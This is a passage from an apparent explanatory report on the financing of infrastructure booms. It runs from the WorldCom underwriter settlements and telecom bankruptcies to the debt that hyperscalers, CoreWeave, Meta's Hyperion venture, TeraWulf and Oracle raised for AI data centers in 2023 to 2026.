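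Cote did not find the banks liable. She held that a jury could reasonably decide that they had missed red flags, and she considered three:

- WorldCom reported much lower line costs, relative to revenue, than AT&T and Sprint, its closest competitors. A jury could treat this as a red flag, even though anyone could have made the comparison.
- AT&T and Sprint had written down the value of their networks in 2000, and WorldCom had not. This also went to the jury.
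- WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares. Cote rejected this one, because a motive for fraud did not give the banks reason to think he would commit it.

The banks had relied on letters from Andersen for the unaudited quarterly figures. Cote ruled that the letters counted in the banks' favor but were not enough by themselves.

Before the ruling, several law professors and a committee of the American Bar Association had argued that underwriters' liability no longer suited the way securities were sold. Since the 1980s large companies had been able to register securities in advance and sell them on short notice, which left banks little time to investigate. The banks warned that companies would find it more expensive to raise money if underwriters had to hire their own accountants to repeat the auditor's work. Cote replied that she was not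 requiring that. An underwriter that investigates reasonably has a defense even if it misses the fraud, so the extra cost is smaller than the banks suggested. The time an investigation takes may matter more than its cost to a company that wants to sell bonds within days.

Citigroup had already settled in May 2004, and the other banks refused the investors' offer to settle on the same formula. After the ruling, with a trial due on March 17, 2005, the banks gave up their joint defense and settled within two weeks. *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2005) lists what each one paid.

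| Date of settlement | Bank | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Citigroup | 2,575 |
| March 3, 2005 | Bank of America and Fleet | 460.5 |
| March 4, 2005 | Lehman Brothers | 62.7 |
| March 4, 2005 | Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs, UBS Warburg | 12.5 each |
| March 9, 2005 | ABN AMRO | 278.4 |
| March 9, 2005 | Mitsubishi | 75 |
| March 9, 2005 | BNP, Mizuho | 37.5 each |
| March 10, 2005 | Deutsche Bank | 325 |
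| March 10, 2005 | WestLB | 75 |
| March 10, 2005 | Caboto | 37.5 |
| March 16, 2005 | J.P. Morgan | 2,000 |
| March 16, 2005 | Blaylock | 0.6 |
| March 16, 2005 | Utendahl | 0.2 |

Most of the banks that settled after March 4 paid more than they would have under the original formula. J.P. Morgan was the last large bank to settle. On March 15 Cote published a detailed calculation of the damages the bank might face at trial, and the next day it settled for $630 million more than the investors would have accepted in May 2004.

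The settlements totaled $6.13 billion, which The Washington Times (2005) reported would go to about 830,000 people and institutions. Almost all of it came from banks. Andersen and WorldCom's former directors and officers contributed only about $126 million (Longstreth, 2005, *Breaking the Banks*). Twelve directors paid $24.75 million of that themselves, and ten of them gave up more than a fifth of their combined net worth, excluding homes and retirement accounts. CFO noted that investors reportedly recovered more than half the damages they sought, while lenders in such cases usually get a few cents on the dollar. Some large institutions that had stayed out of the class action settled separately for $651 million.

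### The suits came after the building had slowed

Investors filed the first WorldCom suits in the spring of 2002, about two years into the bust. By then Winstar and Global Crossing were bankrupt, and carriers had cut their orders sharply. No bank agreed to pay until May 2004. Investors also sued over a share offering by TyCom, an undersea cable company, in July and September 2003, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Both cases came too late to have caused the collapse in construction and were attempts to recover losses from it.

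Winstar's suit against Lucent came earlier, but it was a complaint by a borrower whose money had already stopped.

The WorldCom ruling could still have affected the next boom. Longstreth reported that it pushed banks to rethink how they raise capital in public markets. CFO quoted John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, as saying that the banks would have to "upgrade their due-diligence efforts" after paying twice. More careful underwriting should make it harder for weak borrowers to sell bonds, but how much borrowing this has prevented is unknown.

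### What survived

Powell reported that the bankruptcies had caused only minor disruptions to service, that all 23 carriers had managed an orderly transition, and that traffic was still growing very fast. If traffic had doubled every year from 1997, it would have caught up with a 500-fold increase in capacity by about 2006.

The networks survived bankruptcy with smaller debts. WorldCom's bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar, according to PBS (2004). If a company owes $100 million at 8%, it has to earn $8 million a year to pay the interest. If creditors reduce the debt to $36 million, it needs only $2.9 million and can charge less. Lower prices help customers but hurt competitors that still owe their full debts, so a bankruptcy can weaken companies that avoided it.

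Buyers sometimes paid a small fraction of what investors had put in. Investors had put around $6 billion into the satellite telephone company Iridium, and it sold out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon. Iridium is an extreme case because its satellites were already in orbit and had few other uses. A low price or a smaller debt also did not guarantee a good business, and the carrier McLeodUSA went through bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005.

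### How well the comparison with AI holds

Tunguz compares the chipmaker Nvidia with Lucent and finds the similarities striking, but thinks the differences matter. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that AI as a whole is not a speculative mania, citing real revenue, growing adoption by businesses and the financial strength of the largest companies. They do see bubble-like conditions in some parts of the industry, including speculative data center projects and highly valued private AI labs. That distinction seems right, though how much those parts differ from the rest of the industry depends on what one compares.

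So far, AI differs most from fiber in utilization. Carriers built for traffic that had not arrived, while data center developers in 2026 have been short of electricity more than of tenants. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter, nearly twice Lucent's total for 1999, but a supplier's sales are weak evidence of final demand. Lucent had its best year when carriers were installing capacity they would not fill for years, some of it financed by Lucent. AI users' spending is a better measure of demand, and Wang and Chen find that in some parts of the industry capital spending has grown faster than the revenue it brings in.

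The hyperscalers are much stronger borrowers than the new carriers were, though credit ratings alone are weak evidence of this. Standard & Poor's rated WorldCom BBB+ with a stable outlook when the company sold bonds in May 2001, and it went bankrupt 14 months later. Oracle's rating in February 2026 was one step lower, but WorldCom's accounts were false and nothing comparable is known about Oracle. The cash that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn from their existing businesses is stronger evidence. Neoclouds have no such income to fall back on and look more like the carriers of 1999.

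As in the comparison with railways, AI compares poorly with fiber on asset life. New equipment at each end of a cable let old fiber carry more data, so technical progress made installed fiber more useful. Each new generation of AI chips makes installed chips less useful, because it does the same work with less electricity. Data center buildings and grid connections are more like fiber in this respect.

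AI builders also depend on far fewer customers than the carriers did. Some neoclouds and developers get most of their income from one or two tenants, so a single canceled contract could leave them unable to pay their lenders. Having more customers protected the carriers less than it might have, because the internet start-ups among their customers had raised money from the same kinds of investors and failed at about the same time. A developer with Microsoft as its only tenant is probably safer than a neocloud renting to ten young AI companies that all need to raise money next year.

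## 2023 to 2025: AI builders turn from cash to debt

*An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that until 2024 the five largest hyperscalers could comfortably pay for their data centers, dividends and share buybacks out of operating cash. By May 2026 forecasters expected them to spend more than $690 billion on capex that year, almost all of their operating cash. Working backward with Epoch AI's growth rates for capex and operating cash gives a rough estimate of how quickly the surplus shrank.

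| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Operating cash ($ billion) | Capex as a share of operating cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 140 | 370 | 38% |
| 2024 | 240 | 460 | 52% |
| 2025 | 410 | 560 | 72% |
| 2026 | 690 | 690 | about 100% |

These figures are estimates, though the one for 2024 is close to Bloomberg's $250 billion. Because hyperscalers also pay their shareholders from operating cash, they began to borrow heavily before capex had used all of it. Their bond sales rose from $20 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025, mostly in the last four months of the year. Eufinger and Sakasai report that analysts expected Oracle's 2026 capex to be about twice its operating cash and Amazon's to be somewhat more than its own. The analysts expected Alphabet and Meta to have a little operating cash left after capex, and only Microsoft to have much.

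Neoclouds needed outside money from the start. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, CoreWeave (2025) reported these figures:

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16 | 229 | 1,915 |
| Cash from operations | 1 | 1,833 | 2,749 |
| Cash spent on investment | 79 | 3,148 | 8,658 |
| Cash from lenders and shareholders | 81 | 1,788 | 7,465 |

### Loans secured on chips and contracts

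CoreWeave generally orders chips only after a customer has signed a contract for them. The customer agrees to pay for two to five years whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement called take-or-pay. It typically pays 15% to 25% of the contract's value in advance. These prepayments are the main reason CoreWeave's operating cash flow was eight times its revenue in 2023.

On a four-year, $100 million contract with 20% paid in advance, CoreWeave has $20 million when it orders the servers and borrows much of the remaining cost. Installation takes about three months. CoreWeave then bills about $2.1 million a month, but the advance usually covers the final bills, so the last ten months or so bring in no cash. CoreWeave therefore has to collect the money to repay the lender in a little over three years.

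CoreWeave borrows through delayed draw term loans, which it takes in stages as it buys equipment. Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar led the first loan, for up to $2.3 billion, in July 2023. The second, in May 2024, was for up to $7.6 billion. Its lenders also included the investment firm Coatue, the Canadian pension manager CDPQ and funds managed by BlackRock, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024).

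A separate CoreWeave subsidiary took out each loan. The lenders have a claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including its servers and the income from its customer contracts. That income pays the interest and principal, and CoreWeave gets what is left. Every quarter the subsidiary must repay enough to keep its debt under two limits, one based on how much cash the signed contracts should still bring in and the other on the servers' cost minus depreciation.

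The limit based on the servers' cost protects lenders less than it seems to, because depreciation follows an accounting schedule, while resale prices can fall faster. Suppose servers that cost $100 million are worth $60 million in the accounts but would sell for only $35 million. A $45 million loan could be within the limit, but the lenders would lose $10 million if they had to sell the servers.

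CoreWeave takes the first loss if a customer stops paying, because it has put its own money into the servers and guarantees the whole loan. The lenders lose money only if the servers and the guarantee together are worth less than the debt. Both protections could easily fail at once, since a collapse in demand for chips would lower the servers' price and damage the rest of CoreWeave's business. CoreWeave also relied on few customers. Fortune (2025) reported that two of them provided 77% of its 2024 revenue.

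The interest rate on CoreWeave's 2024 loan depended heavily on its customers' credit. CoreWeave paid 6 to 6.5 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate, to finance contracts with investment-grade customers, and 13 points over SOFR for other contracts. Lenders also limited those other contracts to 35% of the collateral and of the expected cash. From January 2026, they required contracts to bring in at least 1.4 times the payments on the debt. A subsidiary that just met this minimum could lose 28% of its expected cash and still make its debt payments.

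These loans were expensive, with CoreWeave paying an average of 14.1% on the first and 10.5% on the second at the end of 2024. Its net interest expense for the year was $361 million, more than its operating income of $324 million. It had also borrowed $1.3 billion from an equipment maker at 9% to 11%, an arrangement much like Lucent's loans to its customers. Unlike the telecom carriers' discount bonds, CoreWeave's chip loans have a balance that falls as customers pay.

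Chip-backed loans then became cheaper. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion to fund its work for OpenAI, at 4 percentage points over SOFR (CoreWeave). In March 2026 it took an $8.5 billion loan that Moody's rated A3, the first investment-grade financing secured by AI chips, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion in August 2026 at 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The loan lasts about five years but the customer contracts average only three, so the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for its older chips. CoreWeave described this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, but the lenders charged more than on recent loans, so they probably also saw some risk.

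### Hyperion: a separate company for one campus

In October 2025, Meta put Hyperion, a large campus already under construction in Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture will spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections, according to Meta (2025). That budget does not include the AI chips. Meta could have borrowed in its own name to build the campus, as it had revenue of $201 billion and costs of $118 billion in 2025 (Meta (2026)).

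Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle, sold $27.3 billion of bonds. Pimco, BlackRock and other large investors bought them, with BlackRock taking more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new investment* (2025). Blue Owl put in $2.5 billion of equity, according to TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion*, which cites The Information. On those figures, bond investors supplied about 92% of the money that Blue Owl's side raised.

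Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion into the venture at the start. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion. Meta will begin renting the campus in 2029, and the rent will pay the bondholders. The bonds run to 2049, and Beignet repays the principal gradually, so no large sum should remain due at the end (Business Standard).

Each lease lasts only four years, although Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total. The initial leases commit Meta to $12.31 billion of rent, about $3.1 billion a year. The total rent is 45% of what bondholders lent, before any interest. Investors would probably not have lent for 24 years against a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee.

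A residual value guarantee is a tenant's promise to make up part of the loss if a property is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. Meta's guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. The agreed sum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time, according to the quarterly accounts of Meta (2026). If Meta leaves when the agreed sum is $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta could owe up to $10 billion.

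The guarantee protects bondholders fully only if the agreed sum covers the remaining debt. If Beignet makes equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049 at the bonds' 6.58% interest rate, it will owe about $24 billion in 2033, $20 billion in 2037, $15 billion in 2041 and $8.5 billion in 2045. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan reported that the agreed sum stays above the debt throughout, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation. The full schedule is not public. If Meta renewed its lease in 2045, it would owe rent for the last four years of the bonds.

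In *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, the environmental law group Earthjustice asked Louisiana's utility regulator to examine the new arrangement. According to the filing, if Meta left, Beignet would sell the campus and pay the bondholders first. If the sale did not cover the bonds plus Blue Owl's investment and a profit on it, Meta would pay the difference. Meta also guarantees the rent, but the electricity contract is with Laidley, a company that Beignet now owns.

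Meta also took on most of the construction risk. It must pay for cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget, and it owes rent even if the buildings are late, although it gets credits for that later (findvalue23, in *Study*, an investor's newsletter). Taking on this risk helped the bonds earn an A+ rating from S&P, one step below Meta's own, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. Bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay.

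Hyperion's lenders still received more interest than Meta's ordinary bondholders. findvalue23 compares Hyperion's 6.58% with 5.44% on Meta bonds due in 2053 and estimates the extra cost over the life of the deal at about $6.5 billion. That estimate is too high because it assumes the debt never shrinks. With gradual repayment and the full 1.14-point gap in rates, the extra cost is about $5 billion. Meta could perhaps have borrowed for less even through Beignet. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that lenders competed fiercely for the deal once Meta offered its guarantee. The bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began.

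### What stays off the balance sheet

Meta's balance sheet for March 2026 showed $58.75 billion of bonds. Adding Hyperion's bonds would raise that by 46%, but Meta does not count those as its own debt. It also records no liability for the guarantee, because it thinks a payment is not probable. The balance sheet does include Meta's share of the venture, worth $2.37 billion.

Companies must generally include another entity in their accounts if they control the activities that matter most to its finances and share substantially in its gains or losses. Meta argues that the most important decisions for Hyperion are about how the campus would be sold or rented to somebody else, and that it does not control them. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it among the most difficult judgments in the audit. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column, questioned how a debt could be off Meta's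 balance sheet when Meta was so clearly exposed to it. The column also warned other companies against copying the deal, since another auditor might disagree.

Meta discloses the obligation in the notes to its accounts, where it reports that it could lose at most $45.99 billion, counting its investment, the committed rent, its future contributions and the entire guarantee. It would lose that much only if the campus became worthless, and it would have had the use of the campus in return for the rent. But most of this exposure does not appear on the balance sheet, and neither do $182.88 billion of other leases that Meta had signed but that had not yet begun.

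Hyperion also reduces Meta's reported capex, because the venture pays for construction and Meta pays rent later as an operating expense. Eufinger and Sakasai put hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion, so comparing capex with operating cash understates how much they are building.

BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt. It finds that hyperscalers still raise most of their outside money from ordinary bonds. But insuring those bonds against default became more expensive in 2025, especially for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings.

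The off-balance-sheet deals tie hyperscalers to private credit funds, insurers, and the banks that provide credit lines to the special purpose vehicles. BIS sees three ways these ties could spread financial trouble: a vehicle might be unable to refinance a loan when it falls due, private credit funds might all pull back in a downturn, or lenders might call on the hyperscalers' guarantees.

Gradual repayment protects Hyperion from most of the refinancing risk, but the guarantee could be costly for Meta. Meta would be most likely to leave if it needed less computing, and other AI companies would probably need less at the same time. The campus would then sell for a low price, and Meta would have to make up the difference while its business was weakening.

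### TeraWulf: a bond that relies on Google

Smaller developers do not have a credit rating like Meta's to support a project's borrowing. In August 2025 TeraWulf, the former bitcoin miner, agreed to rent data center space at Lake Mariner in New York to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company. Google agreed to backstop $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's rent and raised this to $3.2 billion within days to support an expansion.

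In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for about 14% of TeraWulf, up from 8% under the first agreement (The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google's $3.2B Backing* (2025)). TeraWulf's shares rose nearly 60% on the day of the first announcement. Google would have to pay only if Fluidstack failed to, so it got a possible share in TeraWulf's growth without funding the construction.

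In October a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of 7.75% bonds due in 2030 (TeraWulf (2025)). *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres* (Fu, Tipping and Boyer (2026)) classes them as high-yield bonds. Interest costs $248 million a year. Fluidstack's leases are worth $6.7 billion over ten years, an average of $670 million a year (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*). The rent comfortably covers the interest but is not enough to repay the $3.2 billion by 2030, so TeraWulf will probably need a new loan.

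If Fluidstack fails after moving in, Google pays the rent up to a limit of a little under half the total, and TeraWulf could look for a new tenant in the meantime. Bondholders are less well protected during construction, because Google promised to cover Fluidstack's rent, and tenants do not normally owe rent on an unfinished building. Bondholders have first claim on the subsidiary's assets and on a Fluidstack account, and until the expansion is complete they also hold Google's warrants as collateral (The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025)). Those warrants would probably be worth very little if TeraWulf ran out of money halfway through.

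A backstop therefore gives lenders less protection than Meta's promises did at Hyperion. It was still valuable enough that TeraWulf and Fluidstack used one again for a campus in Abernathy, Texas, where Google backstopped $1.3 billion of rent (Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*).

### Why developers chose Rule 144A

Hyperion and TeraWulf both sold their bonds under Rule 144A. This 1990 US rule lets large institutions such as pension funds, insurers and hedge funds, but not ordinary savers, buy and trade securities not registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Buyers must generally hold at least $100 million of securities issued by companies unaffiliated with them.

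A developer can sell these bonds quickly because the SEC does not have to review a registration first, which helps when a tenant wants its building by a certain date. Chris Lozinak of the property firm Newmark said in Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds The SEC Never Sees* that developers can also raise very large sums and adapt the terms to each project, for example by setting a maturity late enough for the building to be finished and earning rent. Riskier borrowers can use the market too.

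Data center developers had rarely sold bonds under Rule 144A before the Hyperion deal. Over the following months, Applied Digital, CoreWeave, Hut 8 and the data center business of Related Companies together sold more than $40 billion of these bonds, according to Bisnow.

In exchange, developers have fewer potential buyers and often pay more interest. Global Finance reports that investors can earn one to two percentage points more on private deals than on publicly traded bonds. The public also learns less about the terms, and investors have narrower grounds to sue if the offering documents turn out to be false.

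### Are the debts safe?

John Medina, an analyst at Moody's, makes the main argument for these deals. He told Fu and colleagues that developers build very little without a tenant, and that lenders can expect a highly rated technology company with a 15-year lease to keep paying rent even if AI disappoints. He distinguishes the debt's risk from the market's, and expects Rule 144A data center bonds to be among the last to show trouble.

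Lenders also think they could recover a good deal of their money from a failed project. Maniesh Khatri of the German bank NORD/LB said that other tenants quickly take empty space where electricity is scarce. Goldman Sachs estimated that occupancy could drop to about 79% if demand fell 20% between 2025 and 2030. Rents would probably fall, but most buildings would still have tenants.

The loans are in some ways more cautious than those of the telecom boom. Hyperion and CoreWeave repay principal while rent or contract income is coming in. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* also reports that no customer made up more than 35% of its contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, compared with 85% for its largest customer a year earlier.

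Medina's argument is strongest where the lease lasts longer than the debt, as at Lake Mariner. Hyperion's leases are much shorter than its bonds, so its investors rely on the guarantee. CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 had neither a contract long enough to cover its term nor a hyperscaler's guarantee.

Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* objects that some of these bonds run to 2049 while the chips in the buildings last three to five years. This is less alarming for Hyperion because the bonds did not pay for the chips. But someone will have to buy new chips several times before 2049, and if nobody thinks that is worthwhile, the campus will lose much of its value. Meta would bear most of that loss, as long as it could pay.

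The more serious problem is that many of the deals depend on the same few companies. Meta backs both Hyperion and El Paso, and Google has backed Fluidstack's rent at two TeraWulf sites. A $14 billion bond for a campus in Michigan, which the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated BBB, relies entirely on rent from Oracle. An insurer that bought Meta's own bonds as well as Hyperion's and El Paso's would own three securities that all depend on Meta.

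Some data center bonds are more diversified. The operator DataBank sold bonds backed by 36 data centers with 1,750 customers, so one customer's failure would barely affect the bonds. But that sale raised only $665 million, about a fortieth of the amount borrowed for Hyperion.

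## September 2025 to August 2026: borrowing reaches record size

Oracle had weaker finances than the other hyperscalers when it signed one of the largest cloud contracts ever. On September 10, 2025, the AI lab OpenAI confirmed that it would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, which would require 4.5 gigawatts of data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). The contract averages $60 billion a year, close to the $67 billion in total revenue that Oracle expected for the year to May 2026.

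The contract begins in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*, so most of the construction money had to come before then. Building 4.5 gigawatts of capacity would cost roughly $95 billion to $140 billion, including chips, based on Cleary Gottlieb's figures. Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23.5 billion for the twelve months to February 2026.

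### Borrowing by Oracle and by its landlords

Moody's had already changed its outlook on Oracle from stable to negative in July 2025, a warning that it might lower the company's credit rating. It expected Oracle's AI spending to use much more cash than the business earned, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025).

On September 25 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were also arranging $38 billion of loans for two data centers that the developer Vantage would build for Oracle to use. The Edge Singapore reported in October that $23.25 billion of the loans was for the data center in Texas and $14.75 billion was for the one in Wisconsin.

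Bondholders who later sued Oracle said these loans surprised them seven weeks after the bond sale, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) had reported the amount on September 4, three weeks before the sale.

Like Hyperion's bonds, the loans stay off the tenant's balance sheet, but Oracle's rent repays them, so bond investors had reason to count them as Oracle's debt. In early February 2026, holders of the September bonds still had paper losses of more than $1 billion, about 6% of what they had lent, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026).

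Insuring Oracle's debt with credit default swaps also became more expensive. By December 2025 the price was approaching levels last seen in the financial crisis, according to BondbloX. Carrier Management attributes the jump in price and trading to banks and other investors who were hedging, as J.P. Morgan had done with WorldCom. Buying swaps to hedge pushes up their price, so the increase was probably larger than the change in investors' opinion of Oracle would justify.

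### The February 2026 sale

Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in February 2026. Some accounts, including Eufinger and Sakasai's, give $30 billion because they add $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares. Freshfields (2026), the law firm that advised Oracle, lists the two separately, and Oracle's results describe the $30 billion as a combination of both.

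Investors ordered as much as $126 billion of Oracle's $25 billion bond issue, slightly more than the previous record, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). That allowed Oracle to cut the spread on the 40-year portion to 1.95 percentage points, from the 2.25 first discussed. Oracle's older long-term bonds rose in price, and the price of insuring its debt fell the most since April 2021.

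Oracle's existing bonds gained when it borrowed another $25 billion. Some investors had expected it to sell $40 billion to $60 billion of debt in 2026. Instead, it planned to raise about half of its money from shareholders, including up to $20 billion of new shares sold gradually at market prices, and said it did not expect to sell any more bonds that year.

The statement covered only Oracle's own bonds. Developers could still borrow against Oracle's rent payments, and in April one sold $14 billion of bonds for the site in Michigan.

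### One step above junk

Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex in the year to May 2026, above its $50 billion forecast (Mutua, 2026, *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook*). It expected to spend up to $95 billion the following year, of which customers would repay up to $25 billion. It had also signed about $260 billion of data center leases (Ranganathan, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*).

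On July 9 the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the last step above junk, with a stable outlook (PPC Land, 2026). Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one step higher in early August. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" because it accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle (The Decoder, *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*). Oracle's building leases run for 15 to 19 years and its customer contracts for five at most, so it will have to find new business for the same buildings several times.

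Rating agencies compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. By S&P's method, Oracle's debt was 3.6 times its earnings in May 2026 and would peak at 4.4 times over the next two fiscal years. S&P would consider another downgrade if the ratio stayed above 4.5. At the forecast peak, earnings about 2% below plan would raise the ratio to 4.5. The other four hyperscalers had ratios below 1.

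The price of default insurance on Oracle's debt rose from about 156 basis points in June to a recent peak of 215, an 18-year high, while insurance on its peers cost around 80. At 215 basis points, a lender pays $215,000 a year to insure $10 million for five years. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies about a 3.6% chance of default each year, or 16% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because the price also includes a return for the seller and the effect of the banks' hedging.

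### A lender refuses in Michigan

In December 2025 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, the majority owner of Hyperion, would not fund a $10 billion data center in Saline Township, Michigan. Related Digital was developing the site for Oracle to use in its work for OpenAI. A source told Reuters that Blue Owl thought the leases were less favorable than those in its earlier Oracle deals, according to Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion* (2025).

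The Financial Times also mentioned concern about Oracle's debt, but Blue Owl denied that this was why it was not in the Michigan deal. Oracle said Related Digital had chosen a better partner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025).

Later events fit the explanation about leases. Bank of America was trying to raise $14 billion of debt, and other investors had balked at the risks by late January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026). Lenders wanted a guarantee that Oracle would pay regardless of how much capacity it used, and Oracle agreed to revise some lease terms, BondbloX reported. Even then, Bank of America could not sell enough shorter-term debt at a lower yield. The bond investor Pimco then offered to finance the project privately on terms that gave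 investors more protection, according to CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal*.

The $16 billion financing came together on April 24, 2026. Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, and Bank of America sold $14 billion of Rule 144A bonds due in 2045, of which Pimco bought about $10 billion. The bonds pay 7.5% interest and sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* by Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong. Hyperion's bonds pay 6.58%. On $14 billion, the difference is about $130 million in the first year, though Oracle's weaker credit would account for some of that.

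The final leases strongly favor the lenders. Oracle must start paying rent on a fixed date and cannot cancel because a building is late, according to KBRA. The rent is enough to repay the bonds before the leases end, so investors do not need Oracle to renew. But KBRA expects the project's income to average only 1.14 times its debt payments, whereas CoreWeave's lenders required 1.4. A 12% shortfall in rent would leave the project unable to make its debt payments in full. The financing comes to about $16 million per megawatt, which is too little to cover the chips, so someone else will have to pay for them.

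Blue Owl's reported refusal did not stop the project. KBRA dates the start of construction to November 2025, before the refusal, while Reuters puts it in February, according to The Star's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center* (2026). They may be counting different stages. If construction began in November, it went on for five months before the bond sale, and the owners presumably paid for it. In April Related Digital (2026) said the first buildings were on schedule.

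This was a fairly easy test, because Oracle still had an investment-grade rating and the project attracted two of the world's largest investment firms. A developer with an unrated tenant could not count on the same rescue. Pimco also might not want to buy $10 billion of the next bond like this. In April it was already planning to sell some of its Michigan debt to other large investors, according to Energy Connects' *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* (2026). The bonds later fell to 95 cents on the dollar, which raised their yield to about 8% and gave buyers of similar bonds a reason to ask for as much.

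### How much the industry borrowed

The stronger hyperscalers borrowed similar amounts and paid less. On October 30, 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, including 40-year bonds at a spread of 110 basis points, a little over half the spread Oracle paid in February 2026. Alphabet sold $25 billion in November, and in February 2026 it became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond. Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon sold more than $80 billion of dollar bonds in the first quarter of 2026, including Oracle's $25 billion, which leaves at least $55 billion for Alphabet and Amazon.

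Riskier developers also found buyers for their bonds. In April, Meridian, a joint venture that includes Fluidstack, sold $5.7 billion of high-yield bonds for two data centers in Indiana, and investors ordered more than three times that amount. As at Lake Mariner, Google backstops Fluidstack's rent. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) says that tenants in such deals often pay rent into a "lockbox", an account controlled by a trustee. The trustee sets aside money for the bondholders before the developer receives any.

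The widest count comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose figures Ajmera (2026) reports. The published totals cover different borrowers, markets and dates.

| Period | Amount ($ billion) | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 93 | US investment-grade bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | Carrier Management |
| 2025 | 109 | Bonds of those four and Microsoft | Eufinger and Sakasai |
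| January to March 2026 | Over 80 | Dollar bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle | Energy Connects |
| January to April 2026 | 26.6 | US high-yield bonds for AI infrastructure | White & Case |
| January to mid-May 2026 | 152 | Bonds of the five hyperscalers | Eufinger and Sakasai |
| January to May 2026 | Nearly 236 | AI-related debt worldwide | Ajmera |
| Start of 2025 to April 2026 | At least 290 | Debt arranged for hyperscaler projects | Barbuscia and colleagues |

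Adding these figures together would count many bonds two or three times. Morgan Stanley's $236 billion probably includes most of the hyperscalers' $152 billion and the $26.6 billion of high-yield bonds. If it includes all of both, the remaining amount, about $57 billion, covers all other borrowing, such as the Michigan bonds and borrowing by chip companies. The $290 billion covers a longer period and includes loans to developers, so it only partly overlaps with the other totals.

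Morgan Stanley's count was four times as high as a year earlier, and the bank forecast nearly $570 billion for all of 2026. Reaching that total would take about $48 billion a month from June to December, close to the $47 billion a month from January to May. The need for money was unlikely to ease soon. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 across the six largest hyperscalers, counting SpaceX as the sixth.

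### Why heavy supply raises spreads

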